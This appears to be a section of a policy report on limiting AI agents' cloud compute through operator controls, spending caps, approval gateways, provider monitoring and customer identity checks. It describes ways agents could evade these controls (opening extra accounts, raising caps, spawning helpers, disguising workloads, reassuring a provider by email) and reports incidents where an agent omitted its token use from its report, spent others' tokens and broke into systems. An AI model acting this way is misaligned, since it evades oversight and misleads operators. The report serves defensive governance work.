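Most cloud agents work through their operator's account, so the operator can limit their compute without waiting for a provider or a government to act. These limits apply at different points in a request, from the credential the agent presents to the log of what it did. They work regardless of the agent's reasons, which an operator can't reliably determine: an agent might want extra machines for its task, out of habit or for something else.

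### Credentials and accounts

An operator can give an agent a credential that covers only what its task requires and expires soon after the task ends. Another agent that finds the expired credential in a file a month later can't use it. A narrow credential would probably have saved PocketOS's database, because a token actually limited to web domains couldn't have deleted a storage volume.

But an agent can still misuse a narrow credential before it expires, and whatever the agent creates with it can remain afterward. If a credential expires after an hour, a machine started in the 59th minute keeps running. If that machine has its own role, its programs can keep getting new credentials for that role. Narrow credentials are also harder to set up when an agent uses its user's permissions, as many coding agents do. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026)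 reports that AWS has previewed separate identities for agents, which should make it easier to give an agent less access than its user has.

Putting the agent in a separate account keeps it away from live systems unless someone gives it a credential for them. The account also has its own bill, so unexpected machines stand out. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a guide from the consultancy Convective, includes separate accounts among the controls to set before anyone gets access. A separate account doesn't restrict what the agent does inside it, though. Each new account also usually comes with its own quota, so an agent that can open accounts can raise its own total limit. For example, ten accounts with quotas of 256 vCPUs each would give it 2,560 vCPUs.

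### Machine types, regions and quotas

The operator can also restrict which machines the agent may start and where. An agent that tests websites has little use for GPUs, and without them it can't run a large model at a useful speed. Restricting the agent to one region limits how many machines it can start, because AWS sets a separate quota for each region. A quota of 32 machines per region would allow 480 across 15 regions. People also tend to check the region they normally use, so machines in another region could run for longer before anyone noticed. Neither restriction shows whether a permitted machine is running tests or mining cryptocurrency.

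A quota limits how many machines run at once, so an operator can calculate the most an agent could spend before anyone notices. If the most expensive set of machines within the quota costs $20 an hour, and nobody checks the account for the 62 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent can spend at most $1,240. An operator can keep this figure low by requesting no more quota than the work needs and by denying the agent permission to request an increase.

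However, a quota doesn't limit how long machines run. The same quota lets 32 machines run for an hour, using 32 machine-hours, or for a 30-day month, using 23,040.

### Approval for new machines

Operators can require a person to approve a request before the provider receives it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes such a system for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. A gateway holds the request and lets a person see who made it, why, and what it would change. The approval covers one exact command and expires, so approval for four machines can't be used for 400, or for another four next week.

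The design restricts agents more as the risk to live systems grows. Agents can read data anywhere without approval. They can make changes freely in development, must notify someone when they make changes in staging (a test copy of the live system), and need approval to make changes in production. They need approval to delete anything in development or staging, and they can't delete anything in production.

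This order makes sense for preventing outages but is less suited to limiting compute. A GPU costs as much in a development account as in a live one, yet this design lets an agent create things in development without asking. The design partly makes up for this by limiting how much each agent can spend and how many changes it can make in a given period. An operator worried about compute could also require approval in every environment above a certain number of machines.

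Requiring approval stops a strange request only if the reviewer recognises it as strange. The approval also covers only the request, so a reviewer who approves a machine for testing has no further say if the agent later uses it for something else.

### Why a billing alert is not a cap

A billing alert notifies the operator after money has been spent but, unlike a cap, doesn't stop further spending. Suppose an agent starts machines costing $20 an hour at noon on Friday, and its operator has set an alert at $100. Spending reaches that amount at 5 p.m. If the billing data takes 12 hours to catch up, AWS sends the alert at 5 a.m. on Saturday, when the agent has spent $340. If the operator doesn't read it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the total is $1,360.

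AWS can also respond automatically when spending reaches a set share of the budget, for example by applying a policy that denies permission to create more resources. In this example, the policy would take effect on Saturday morning and prevent new machines from being created, but the existing ones would run all weekend and the bill would still be $1,360.

Until recently, large cloud providers offered few stricter controls. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services should cut customers off at a set amount unless they opt out. He says AWS's new spend limits date from 16 September 2026 and a similar Google Cloud feature from July. Convective still wrote in December that AWS doesn't sell a hard limit. This remains true for many customers because AWS is releasing the feature gradually.

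An AWS spend limit pauses the whole project and stops its resources when spending reaches a set monthly amount. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a much narrower control, which caps spending on one service in one project. Only four services qualify, including Google's Gemini models and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. Ordinary virtual machines don't qualify. Google also takes time to enforce the cap, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime.

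| Control | At the limit | Machines already running |
|---|---|---|
| AWS billing alert | AWS sends a message | Keep running |
| AWS budget that denies new resources | AWS blocks new resources | Keep running |
| AWS spend limit | AWS pauses the project | Stop |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Google blocks new use of one service | Keep running and costing money |

AWS customers can choose to have some controls start earlier. AWS can block new resources about seven days before it expects a project to reach its limit, and pause idle ones two days later. These controls suit a bill that rises slowly, but the DN42 agent spent about $270 an hour and would have used up a $500 limit in less than two hours. AWS also counts a GPU machine as idle only after 14 days of almost no activity, so the pause would eventually stop a machine the agent had forgotten but not one that was mining coins.

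A cap may not restrain an agent that has permission to change it, such as one that works with a project owner's credentials. An AWS project owner can raise the limit at any time, and AWS says the change takes effect immediately. On Google Cloud, anyone with the right billing permission can lift a cap, which then won't apply again that month unless someone raises the amount.

Even if a spending cap works perfectly, the agent can still spend up to it. At October's transaction price of $2.74 per hour, $500 buys about 182 hours on an H100. A cap also has no effect on compute that the agent gets for free, buys from another provider or steals from a third party.

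### Expiry dates and logs

An operator can set machines to shut down after a certain time unless somebody renews them. This is the best remedy for a machine that an agent started for a good reason and left running, because it requires no alarm or investigation. It is less effective against an agent that is trying to keep its compute and can start a replacement or change the expiry date. An automatic scaling group will also replace an expired machine, so the group itself needs an expiry date.

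A time limit has to apply to the machine, because a limit on the agent may stop only the agent, and a machine it started earlier can keep running. The drawback is that the limit may shut a machine down an hour before it finishes a week-long job.

An operator needs a log to find out what an agent did, although the log can't prevent any of it. OpenAI's model omitted its token use from its final report, and the company learned about that use from an audit three months later. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, so operators usually keep it in an account the agent can't access.

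Zhu and Wang's system checks what agents acquire and keeps a log in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint linking it to the one before. To detect tampering, a separately written program checks the entries against one another. Zhu and Wang altered the records in 89 ways, in most cases updating the fingerprints to match, and the program detected every change. But an unaltered log can still be incomplete if an agent acted through a route the system doesn't record.

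### Permission to buy and permission to use

Under all of these limits, an agent can still buy a machine that turns out to be much more powerful than the operator intended. AWS addresses part of this problem by requiring separate permission to attach a role. Zhu and Wang propose a more general solution in which permission to buy something doesn't include permission to use it. A program called a broker makes all the agent's purchases and checks each one before handing it over.

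In their example of the $20 read-only machine that arrives with an administrator's credential, the purchase goes through six steps:

1. The agent proposes the purchase, including the kind of machine, its purpose and the most it should be able to do. The broker checks this against the task's permissions.
2. The broker reserves the $20 so that no other purchase can use it.
3. The broker dispatches the order with an identifying key. If the connection fails and the broker has to repeat the order, the key shows that it is the same purchase.
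4. The provider delivers the machine, and the broker quarantines it by keeping the credential in a vault that the agent can't open.
5. The broker resolves what the machine can really do by asking the provider about its role, its network connections and whether its credential can be passed on. It finds the administrator's rights.
6. The broker decides whether to activate the machine, taking into account everything the operator's agents already hold. An administrator's rights far exceed permission to read, so the broker refuses and the machine stays in quarantine.

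A budget would not have stopped this purchase. If the machine had matched the order, the agent would have received a reference to it that works only through the broker. Each later use needs a single-use permit, which the broker checks again when the agent acts. The action fails if the operator has withdrawn a permission in the meantime.

The same check covers free resources. If an agent that is allowed one active helper signs up for four free ones under different names, the broker counts them by who controls them and activates only one. When an agent gets a refund for a credential, the money returns to its budget, but the credential still counts against its limit until the provider confirms that nobody can use it. Otherwise an agent allowed one credential could get a refund and buy another while the first still worked. The rules can also limit combinations, for example by letting an agent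 have access to sensitive data or permission to publish on the internet, but not both.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 sequences of events involving five kinds of resource: a paid service, an allowance for using an online service, a computing environment, a credential and a new agent. The system accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, five at delivery, 25 at activation and ten when the agent tried to use the resource. They also tried six simpler checks that used only information such as the price or the access requested. Each accepted all 60 sequences, but Zhu and Wang had built the sequences to pass those checks. The result illustrates the gap but does not measure how often real budget tools miss a bad purchase.

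These tests used harmless records in place of real purchases, and no AI model chose the actions. In a further test with containers (isolated programs) on one computer, the system completed both safe cases and blocked all 16 unsafe ones. These results are good evidence that the software follows its rules against the misuse its designers expected, but weaker evidence about how it would handle an agent that looks for misuse they didn't expect.

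The proofs assume that every acquisition and every later use passes through the broker. The version Zhu and Wang tested therefore excludes general command lines and direct network access, but most coding agents have a command line and many can use the internet. An operator who wanted the full guarantee would have to remove these or ensure they couldn't lead to new accounts, machines or credentials. Either change would considerably restrict an agent whose usefulness depends on running almost any program.

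The broker may also lack the information it needs. It requires 39 pieces of information about each purchase. Zhu and Wang checked 32 public sources for each item, mainly specifications for payments and agent communication, and found it missing in 1,230 of 1,248 cases. The broker would have to get most of the information from the provider, and when it can't confirm what a machine can do, it keeps the machine in quarantine. This is safe, but it might block many ordinary purchases until someone writes a connection for each provider.

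### One budget for all of an operator's agents

Zhu and Wang's broker pools its limits across grants from the same operator, so an agent can't reset a limit by getting another grant. Ordinary budgets need a similar rule because agents can start other agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a contract that lists what it may use, how long it may run and when it must stop. When an agent delegates work, the resources for that work come out of its own allowance.

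An operator can limit the total compute a group of agents uses by requiring each agent to give its helpers part of its own allowance. If an agent with 100 GPU-hours gives one helper 60 and another 30, it has 10 left, and the group's total can't exceed 100 however the helpers divide their shares among helpers of their own. If every new agent instead receives a fresh allowance of 100, the agents can raise the group's total by starting more agents. The first agent and its two helpers have 300 GPU-hours between them. If each helper starts two more, the group has 700, and after another round it has 1,500.

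Groups of agents can also waste money unintentionally. Ye and Tan describe a team of four research agents in which two kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets.

Ye and Tan tested shared budgets on 50 research topics, using three agents for each. The agents' allowances never added up to more than the shared budget, but in one run an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The token count for a request to the model is available only after the request has finished, so the software can block the next request but not the one that exceeds the allowance.

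A single request for machines can overshoot a limit by much more. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that reserves the most an action could use before starting it, then corrects the figure afterwards. A similar system for GPUs would count a request for eight GPUs for a day as 192 GPU-hours and refuse it if the agent had only 100 left. Agent libOS also counts each action's usage against every agent above the one that took it, so an agent can't avoid its own limit by passing work to a helper.

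These systems work only if their arithmetic is right. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), another tool for dividing budgets among agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 units could have given a helper minus 50 and ended up with 150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

The shared budget also has to cover different kinds of spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that limits each person's total spending across all AI models and also sets limits on each workflow. The gateway blocks requests once the person reaches any of these limits. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS has previewed a gateway with dollar limits for users, groups or roles. Both gateways control the use of models, but an agent can also rent machines and buy other services. The Codex user had a limit on one service, and the agent carried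 on through another. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents pooled the compute of separate test runs, so a limit on each run would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

### What the limits cost

Limits can do harm when a system needs more compute quickly. If an online shop gets a sudden rush of customers and its agent can't add machines because of a quota or an unanswered approval request, the site may slow down or stop. AWS warns that its early block on new resources can cause this, because it stops automatic scaling from launching machines. The hard limit pauses everything in the project, including the website. If the customer then does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

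Willison thinks most people and businesses would prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. That is probably true for experiments, and AWS intends its spend limits mainly for experiments, learning and test environments. The claim is more doubtful for a hospital's booking system, where an hour offline could cost more than the extra machines. The hospital could set a quota with some spare capacity and have somebody on call to raise it.

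It is difficult to choose a limit that prevents waste without interrupting useful work. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the resources that agents used on 144 programming tasks. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 15.4 times its average, and peaks typically lasted a second or two. A hard limit near the average would stop the program during a peak and lose the agent's progress, while one near the peak would leave most of the memory unused most of the time. Past use is an unreliable guide, because when the researchers ran one task three times, the slowest run took 1.8 times as long as the fastest. They measured memory on one computer, but an operator guessing how many machines an agent will need faces a similar problem.

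Limits may also make agents less successful. Ye and Tan gave agents 70 programming problems twice, once with no token limit and up to six attempts, and once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three attempts. The tighter limits reduced token use by 90 percent, but the share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent. The drop could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real effect.

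Waiting for approval takes time too. Half of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured finished in about eight minutes or less, so a ten-minute wait for approval would more than double the time for those tasks. The total delay depends on how often the agent has to ask, so operators have a reason to approve whole plans at once. But a reviewer is more likely to miss one bad step in a long plan.

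Reviewers also get tired. If one request in 500 is harmful and a reviewer sees 50 a day, the reviewer can on average approve everything unread for ten working days before this does any harm, and each of those days makes reading seem less necessary. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article on AWS's rule-checking service, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda says that people who approve every action eventually miss things. Requiring approval only for unusual requests, such as the first GPU or a machine in a new region, would reduce the number of requests and give reviewers more reason to read each one.

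### When the reviewer is another AI

A second AI model's approval doesn't give the operator the same assurance as a person's, even though the model could review every request in seconds and might well catch more mistakes than someone who has already clicked "Approve" 200 times that day.

Two models can misunderstand a request in the same way, especially if they are copies or had similar training. Suppose one request in 100 is bad and the reviewing model normally misses one bad request in ten. At that rate, one request in 1,000 is both bad and approved. But if the requests that misled the agent also mislead the reviewer, it may approve nearly all of them, and the figure is closer to one in 100.

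Even the lower error rate matters for an agent that takes thousands of steps. In a speech reported in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), AWS's Matt Garman said that an agent with that error rate, 0.1 percent, has about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (the exact figure is 37 percent). At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

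The reviewing model also usually relies on the agent's account of the situation. In the trading app test, OpenAI's model decided that it could spend someone else's tokens because they had little real value. Another model reading that explanation might agree, whereas an employee could ask the tokens' owner. An employee may also know things that aren't in the request, such as that the project ended last week. Agents can also influence each other, as they did during the Hugging Face incident.

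Approval by a person also settles who is responsible. An employee who approves 40 machines can explain the decision and answer for it, and the operator can take away their authority to approve more. If one model requests the machines and another approves them, the operator has in effect let its AI systems decide for themselves. An operator can switch from human to model approval without attracting much notice. In Concordat, an agent can request human approval but can't grant it, because the application supplies the function that decides. That function might ask a person, but a developer could also connect it to a model, and the log would then contain an approval that no person gave.

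A fixed rule is a better automatic reviewer for any limit the operator can state exactly, such as a maximum of ten machines. The agent can't change the result by arguing, and the same request always gets the same result. AWS's Greenlight enforces such rules from outside the agent and blocks any tool or network destination that nobody has approved. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. Like Zhu and Wang's broker, Greenlight protects only against actions that pass through it. According to CBINEWS, AWS's documentation warns that the permission check doesn't rule out an agent reaching a different gateway.

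Rules work less well for questions of judgement, such as whether a task needs a GPU. A second model can help with these if the operator lets it refuse requests or pass them to a person, but not approve anything beyond the agent's existing limits. A wrong refusal slows the task, but if the model could raise the limits, a wrong approval would give the agent more compute, and the agent could then request more from the same model.

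## What cloud providers can see and refuse

An operator's limits cover only the operator's own account. A cloud provider can monitor every account it hosts and refuse service to any of them, including one that an agent opened for itself or took over from a stranger. But most research on using providers to oversee AI concerns very large training runs, and an agent might use only a few GPUs.

### Why compute can be controlled at all

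*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable (whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them) and quantifiable, and because very few companies make the most advanced chips. Some of these properties hold better than others for a small rental.

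Large AI systems are detectable because they need huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an AWS cluster with 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At the same rate, the sixteen H100s that can hold a trillion-parameter model draw about 20 kilowatts, less than a thousandth as much, and would not show up in a satellite photograph. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a single copy of a model needs so little compute that it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running it. This is easier for a cloud provider because it knows about every machine it rents out, but it still has to work out which ones are running the model.

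A cloud provider can cut off access to its computing power, however much a customer is renting. It can disconnect a chip within seconds, whereas nobody can recall published model weights. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner of chips can easily expel hackers once it detects them. But a provider has to detect the problem first, and it can exclude an agent only from its own machines.

Compute is also easy to quantify in small amounts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a provider could apply to its billing and usage records:

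Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them running at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations. The provider can calculate this total without knowing anything about the program, but it doesn't show whether anyone authorised the work. Under the proposal, providers would also report such totals only twice a year, which is far too slow to catch an agent that runs machines over a weekend.

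One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration gives governments some influence over who can buy 100,000 new chips, but it has little effect on someone renting sixteen that are already in a data centre.

Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from such controls, partly to protect privacy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also focuses on large-scale use, which it defines as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It acknowledges the drawback that advanced AI might be dangerous even at a smaller scale.

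### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for providers in overseeing AI: securing, record-keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting the data centre, hardware and network, which makes it harder for an agent to steal a model's weights or break into another customer's machines. Heim and colleagues think providers' usual measures are probably enough against opportunistic attackers if customers also invest in security, but not against well-funded experts. Customers remain responsible for their own software and passwords, so the provider's protections don't help much if an agent finds a working access key in a customer's file.

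Cloud providers already record who used which machines and when, so that they can bill customers. These records don't stop an agent, but they can help investigators trace an attack from a rented machine to an account and then to a person or company.

To verify, the provider must actively check something, such as a customer's identity, the kind of work a machine is doing or how much compute it has used. If the work doesn't match what the customer declared, the provider can ask for an explanation.

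A cloud provider can enforce a rule by refusing, slowing or ending a customer's access. Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible for whole accounts. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it. A provider can turn off one suspicious machine, but an agent that still has its credentials may start another. To be sure of stopping the agent, the provider might have to suspend the entire account, which would also shut down the customer's website and everything else in the account.

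Quotas avoid some of this difficulty because they apply before anything suspicious happens. For example, a GPU quota of zero on a new account prevents both people and agents from renting GPUs. Quotas are probably a provider's most useful control over small rentals, but they have much less effect on an established account with a generous quota.

### Checking the customer's identity

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar system for companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

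The proposed full check would apply to customers whose total compute use passes a threshold. The suggested starting threshold is roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023. Providers would keep a running total for each customer and issue warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

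The provider would collect the company's registration details and the names of its directors, board members and senior managers. It would also identify the people who ultimately own or control the company, record their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses, and check the information against government registries. The customer would describe in general terms what the compute was for.

The provider would keep most of this in its own records. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government, for example because they were on a sanctions list, had unclear funding or asked for far more compute than the leading models need.

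Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Sixteen H100s cost about $384,000 a year at October's transaction price, so an agent renting them would take about 130 years to spend that much and 65 years to trigger the first warning. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which keeps the scheme cheap to run but means that nobody would check an agent with a few GPUs.

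In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that seeks compute to copy itself, and they recommend checking that anyone who gets compute is a legitimate legal entity. The threshold would exempt an agent from this check unless the agent was already enormous. But they also suggest a lighter identity check for all customers, building on an existing US plan to make cloud providers identify account holders. This would do more to stop a small agent from opening its own account, since the agent has no legal identity. Models completely failed the identity check in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, but Heim and colleagues warn that AI may make forged documents more convincing.

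The full scheme covers the development of models but not the compute for running them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes including it by having providers report customers who use more compute to run a model than its developers used to train it. That might catch someone running an advanced model on an enormous scale, but it wouldn't catch an agent running one or two copies.

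When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid this, a practice called structuring. An agent that needs only a few machines would stay below a compute threshold without having to split its purchases.

### What a provider can tell without reading the data

Providers usually can't inspect a customer's code or data. But Heim and colleagues found that they already collect customer details, billing records and measurements such as power use and network traffic, and that some also record how hard each chip is working.

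| Signal | What it can suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account age and customer details | Whether the customer is new and the details are consistent | Customers can give false details, and an agent may work in an old account |
| Payment | Who is paying | The agent may be using its operator's card |
| Chip-hours | How many chips the customer rents and for how long | The same number can serve many purposes |
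| Network traffic | Where data is going and how much | Encryption hides the content |
| Power draw and chip activity | What kind of calculation is running | Authorised and unauthorised work can look identical |

Chip-hours are the most reliable of these signals, because customers can hardly alter the provider's own billing records. The others are more useful in combination. For example, a new account that suddenly rents GPUs in three regions deserves more attention than one that has trained image models every week for four years. But a careless operator may give an agent access to an old account like that, and the account's good history makes the agent look safer than it is.

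Some providers also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's data even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope similar technology could let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest. For now, confidential computing mainly protects the customer's privacy and gives the provider less to examine.

### Telling training, serving and mining apart

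Researchers have tested whether such signals can distinguish training a model, serving it (running it to answer requests) and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. In these tests, the signals distinguished them well, especially when nobody was trying to hide what they were running.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. Once a second, they read nine measurements that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. A program that learned from these readings could tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. When they used their knowledge of how the program worked to disguise training, the program caught only 43 to 87 percent of disguises it hadn't seen before.

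A sensor on the power cable can also show whether a GPU is training models, serving them or doing other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of a GPU doing these three kinds of work, and their program classified them with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training. An improved version of the program almost always detected three of them, and it detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But all the recordings came from a single H200, so it is unclear how well the method would work across a data centre with many kinds of chip.

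An external sensor is most useful when the owner of the chips has a reason to falsify the readings. A provider can usually trust readings from its own machines, but a regulator monitoring an AI company's data centre may not be able to trust the company's readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the regulator's case by measuring the power draw of an entire data centre in which one job dominates. That measurement would not distinguish an agent's sixteen GPUs from the other small jobs.

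Mining can also be recognised by its network traffic, because most miners regularly exchange messages with a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises the timing and size of these messages even when they are encrypted, then contacts the suspected pool to check whether it responds like one. The system achieved an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The second step reduced false alarms to below 5 percent, compared with an industry average of about 30 percent. By contrast, *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) reports a method that caught 80 percent of a set of GPU mining programs and wrongly flagged 20 percent of legitimate programs.

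Chip measurements may also help detect cryptocurrency mining, but some of the evidence is weak. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compares a stand-in for a mining program with training on one GPU. The stand-in used about a quarter as much power as training, and the chip reported no activity while it ran. A real miner would normally keep the chip busy to earn more coins, so this difference is probably poor evidence about real mining. The paper also gives no error rates for its readings.

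Even a perfect classifier would not identify an agent that had set up its own copy of a model. The classifier would correctly label the machine as serving a model, which is one of the most common reasons to rent a GPU. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and AWS that serving models makes up 80 to 90 percent of the computing for AI. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says it is also uncertain whether people who misuse models would need enough extra compute to stand out to a provider.

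### Rare cases and false alarms

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high for practical use. Nearly all accounts are legitimate, so a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1 in 100,000 contains an agent with unauthorised compute, for a total of 100 real cases. Suppose the provider's alarm detects all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the other accounts. It would then raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 100 for each real case, so a flagged account would have only about a 1 percent chance of being a real case. With Rahman and Tajdari's false alarm rate of 3.06 percent, there would be about 3,060 false alarms for each real case.

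Repeated checks make this worse. If the alarm has an independent 0.1 percent chance each day of wrongly flagging an account, it will flag about 3 percent of innocent accounts at least once in a month. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably trigger it repeatedly, so fewer accounts would be affected, but those customers would become very frustrated.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an illustration, because nobody knows the real rate. Laboratory tests usually make the problem look easier than it is. For example, Shi and colleagues used roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, but mining would be a tiny part of the traffic on most networks.

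A provider can reduce the share of false alarms by looking first at a group of accounts where real cases are more common. If 1 in 1,000 new accounts with a sudden jump in GPU use were a real case, the same alarm would flag about one innocent account for each real one. However, the provider would then miss agents that use old accounts or have steady GPU use.

The right response also depends on how often the alarm is false. At half an hour per account, reviewing 10,100 flagged accounts would take about 5,050 hours, or two or three people working for a year. A large provider could afford that. It could not reasonably suspend 10,000 innocent customers to stop 100 agents, but it could ask every flagged customer what their machines were doing.

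### When the customer is legitimate

Checking a customer's identity doesn't identify the software acting for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about customer identification in general, where existing obligations require organisations to identify the human but "say nothing about the AI agent". The organisation doesn't know whether the customer authorised the agent, what the agent may do, or whether it is still the agent the customer set up.

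An agent working in a legitimate account therefore passes the check automatically, whatever it does afterwards. The person behind the DN42 scan could have shown AWS a passport, and the agent would still have started the five machines. OpenAI would pass any reasonable identity check, but its agents broke into other companies' systems during a test.

A cloud provider can't always tell from the machines' signals whether an agent is making the requests, because they may look exactly like those of an engineer's script. To distinguish the two, the provider would need some way to identify the agent as well as the customer.

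Knowing the customer still helps, because the provider can contact them. The DN42 agent was spending about $270 an hour, so a phone call after two hours could have kept the bill to around $540 instead of $6,531. Email would be less reliable, because many people let agents read and answer it, and an agent might tell the provider that everything was fine.

An identity check is more useful when the agent has no legitimate customer behind it. The check can then stop the agent from opening an account, or make it depend on a person willing to let it use their identity. That person might not understand what the agent is doing, but investigators would at least have someone to question.

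### Compute outside a provider's view

Each provider sees only its own customers, and some of these are resellers, which rent capacity from a large provider and rent it out again under their own names. The large provider may know a reseller well but know nothing about the people or agents using the machines. Egan and Heim recommend that providers look into such arrangements where relevant, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, note that the proposed US rule also covered resellers.

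Small GPU marketplaces, which connect renters with people or small companies that have spare chips, divide the information further. The marketplace may know who paid, while the owner of the chips can measure the power they use. A small owner is also unlikely to have a team that investigates unusual customers.

An agent could rent access to a model instead of renting GPUs. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that identity checks for training usually involve large customers with long jobs, whereas companies that serve models receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. A customer that sends automated requests all night might be a rogue agent, but is much more likely to be an ordinary business.

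Cloud providers' records don't cover privately owned chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as a main limitation of those records, which also don't show what a customer does with other providers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) expects the gap to grow as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, because more people can then run capable models on their own hardware. The largest models still need expensive chips, which limits where an agent can run them.

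No independent provider is watching when AI companies use their own chips. Heim and colleagues point out that a company that both develops the AI and runs the data centre has less reason to report itself. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and having a regulator carry out direct inspections.

Foreign providers can also accept customers that others refuse. Allison and Triolo put the market for rented computing infrastructure at about $180 billion in 2024, with AWS, Microsoft and Google holding about two thirds of it. Strict checks at these three companies would not have covered the remaining $60 billion or so. An agent needs to find only one seller that doesn't check its customers, though it may have to accept higher prices, older chips or a greater risk of fraud.

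Heim and colleagues argue that splitting work among providers is impractical for a developer trying to stay below a training threshold. The developer might need more than ten providers, and the chips have to exchange data constantly, so separating them slows the work. This argument is much weaker for agents, because ten copies of an agent can work independently, each on a different cloud.

Providers could compare their records to find customers who do this. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies discover which names appear on both of their lists without revealing the other names. It works only if the customer gives both companies matching details, and a match is weak evidence because many businesses use several clouds for good reasons.

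### Privacy and competition

Cloud customers store medical records, business plans and private messages, and many chose their provider partly because it promised not to look at their data. Critics of customer checks therefore worry about what providers would learn and who they would share it with. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an objection that such checks conflict with privacy rules.

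Heim and colleagues reply that providers can learn a lot from billing records and technical measurements without reading any customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari say the same of their chip readings, which contain no text, code or model weights. Heim and colleagues add that their proposal concerns a few large companies, and that European privacy law protects people more strictly than it protects companies.

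The last part of this reply depends on keeping the threshold high. If providers lowered it enough to catch an agent with sixteen GPUs, they would also have to check university researchers, small companies and hobbyists. The main obstacle to adapting the large-scale proposals to agents is that the high threshold that makes the proposals acceptable also makes them miss small rentals. Ansari argues that the privacy problem is greater when providers monitor how people use models, because individual requests can reveal much more about a person than the fact that a company trained a model.

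Governments might misuse the information too. Allison and Triolo describe concerns in France that reports to the US government would expose trade secrets and strengthen American companies' dominance. They suggest developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would confirm that a customer had filed a report but would not routinely pass on the details. This arrangement might reassure allies, but it would be slow if an agent were moving between countries.

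Customer checks could also harm competition. Amazon can hire a compliance department more easily than a provider with twelve employees can, so expensive rules might drive small providers out of the market. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect their own scheme to cost much less, because only a few providers and customers would reach the threshold. As with privacy, this argument is convincing if the checks cover a handful of large customers, but much less so if they cover millions of small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that public agencies could help smaller providers by setting standards and supporting free software for the checks.

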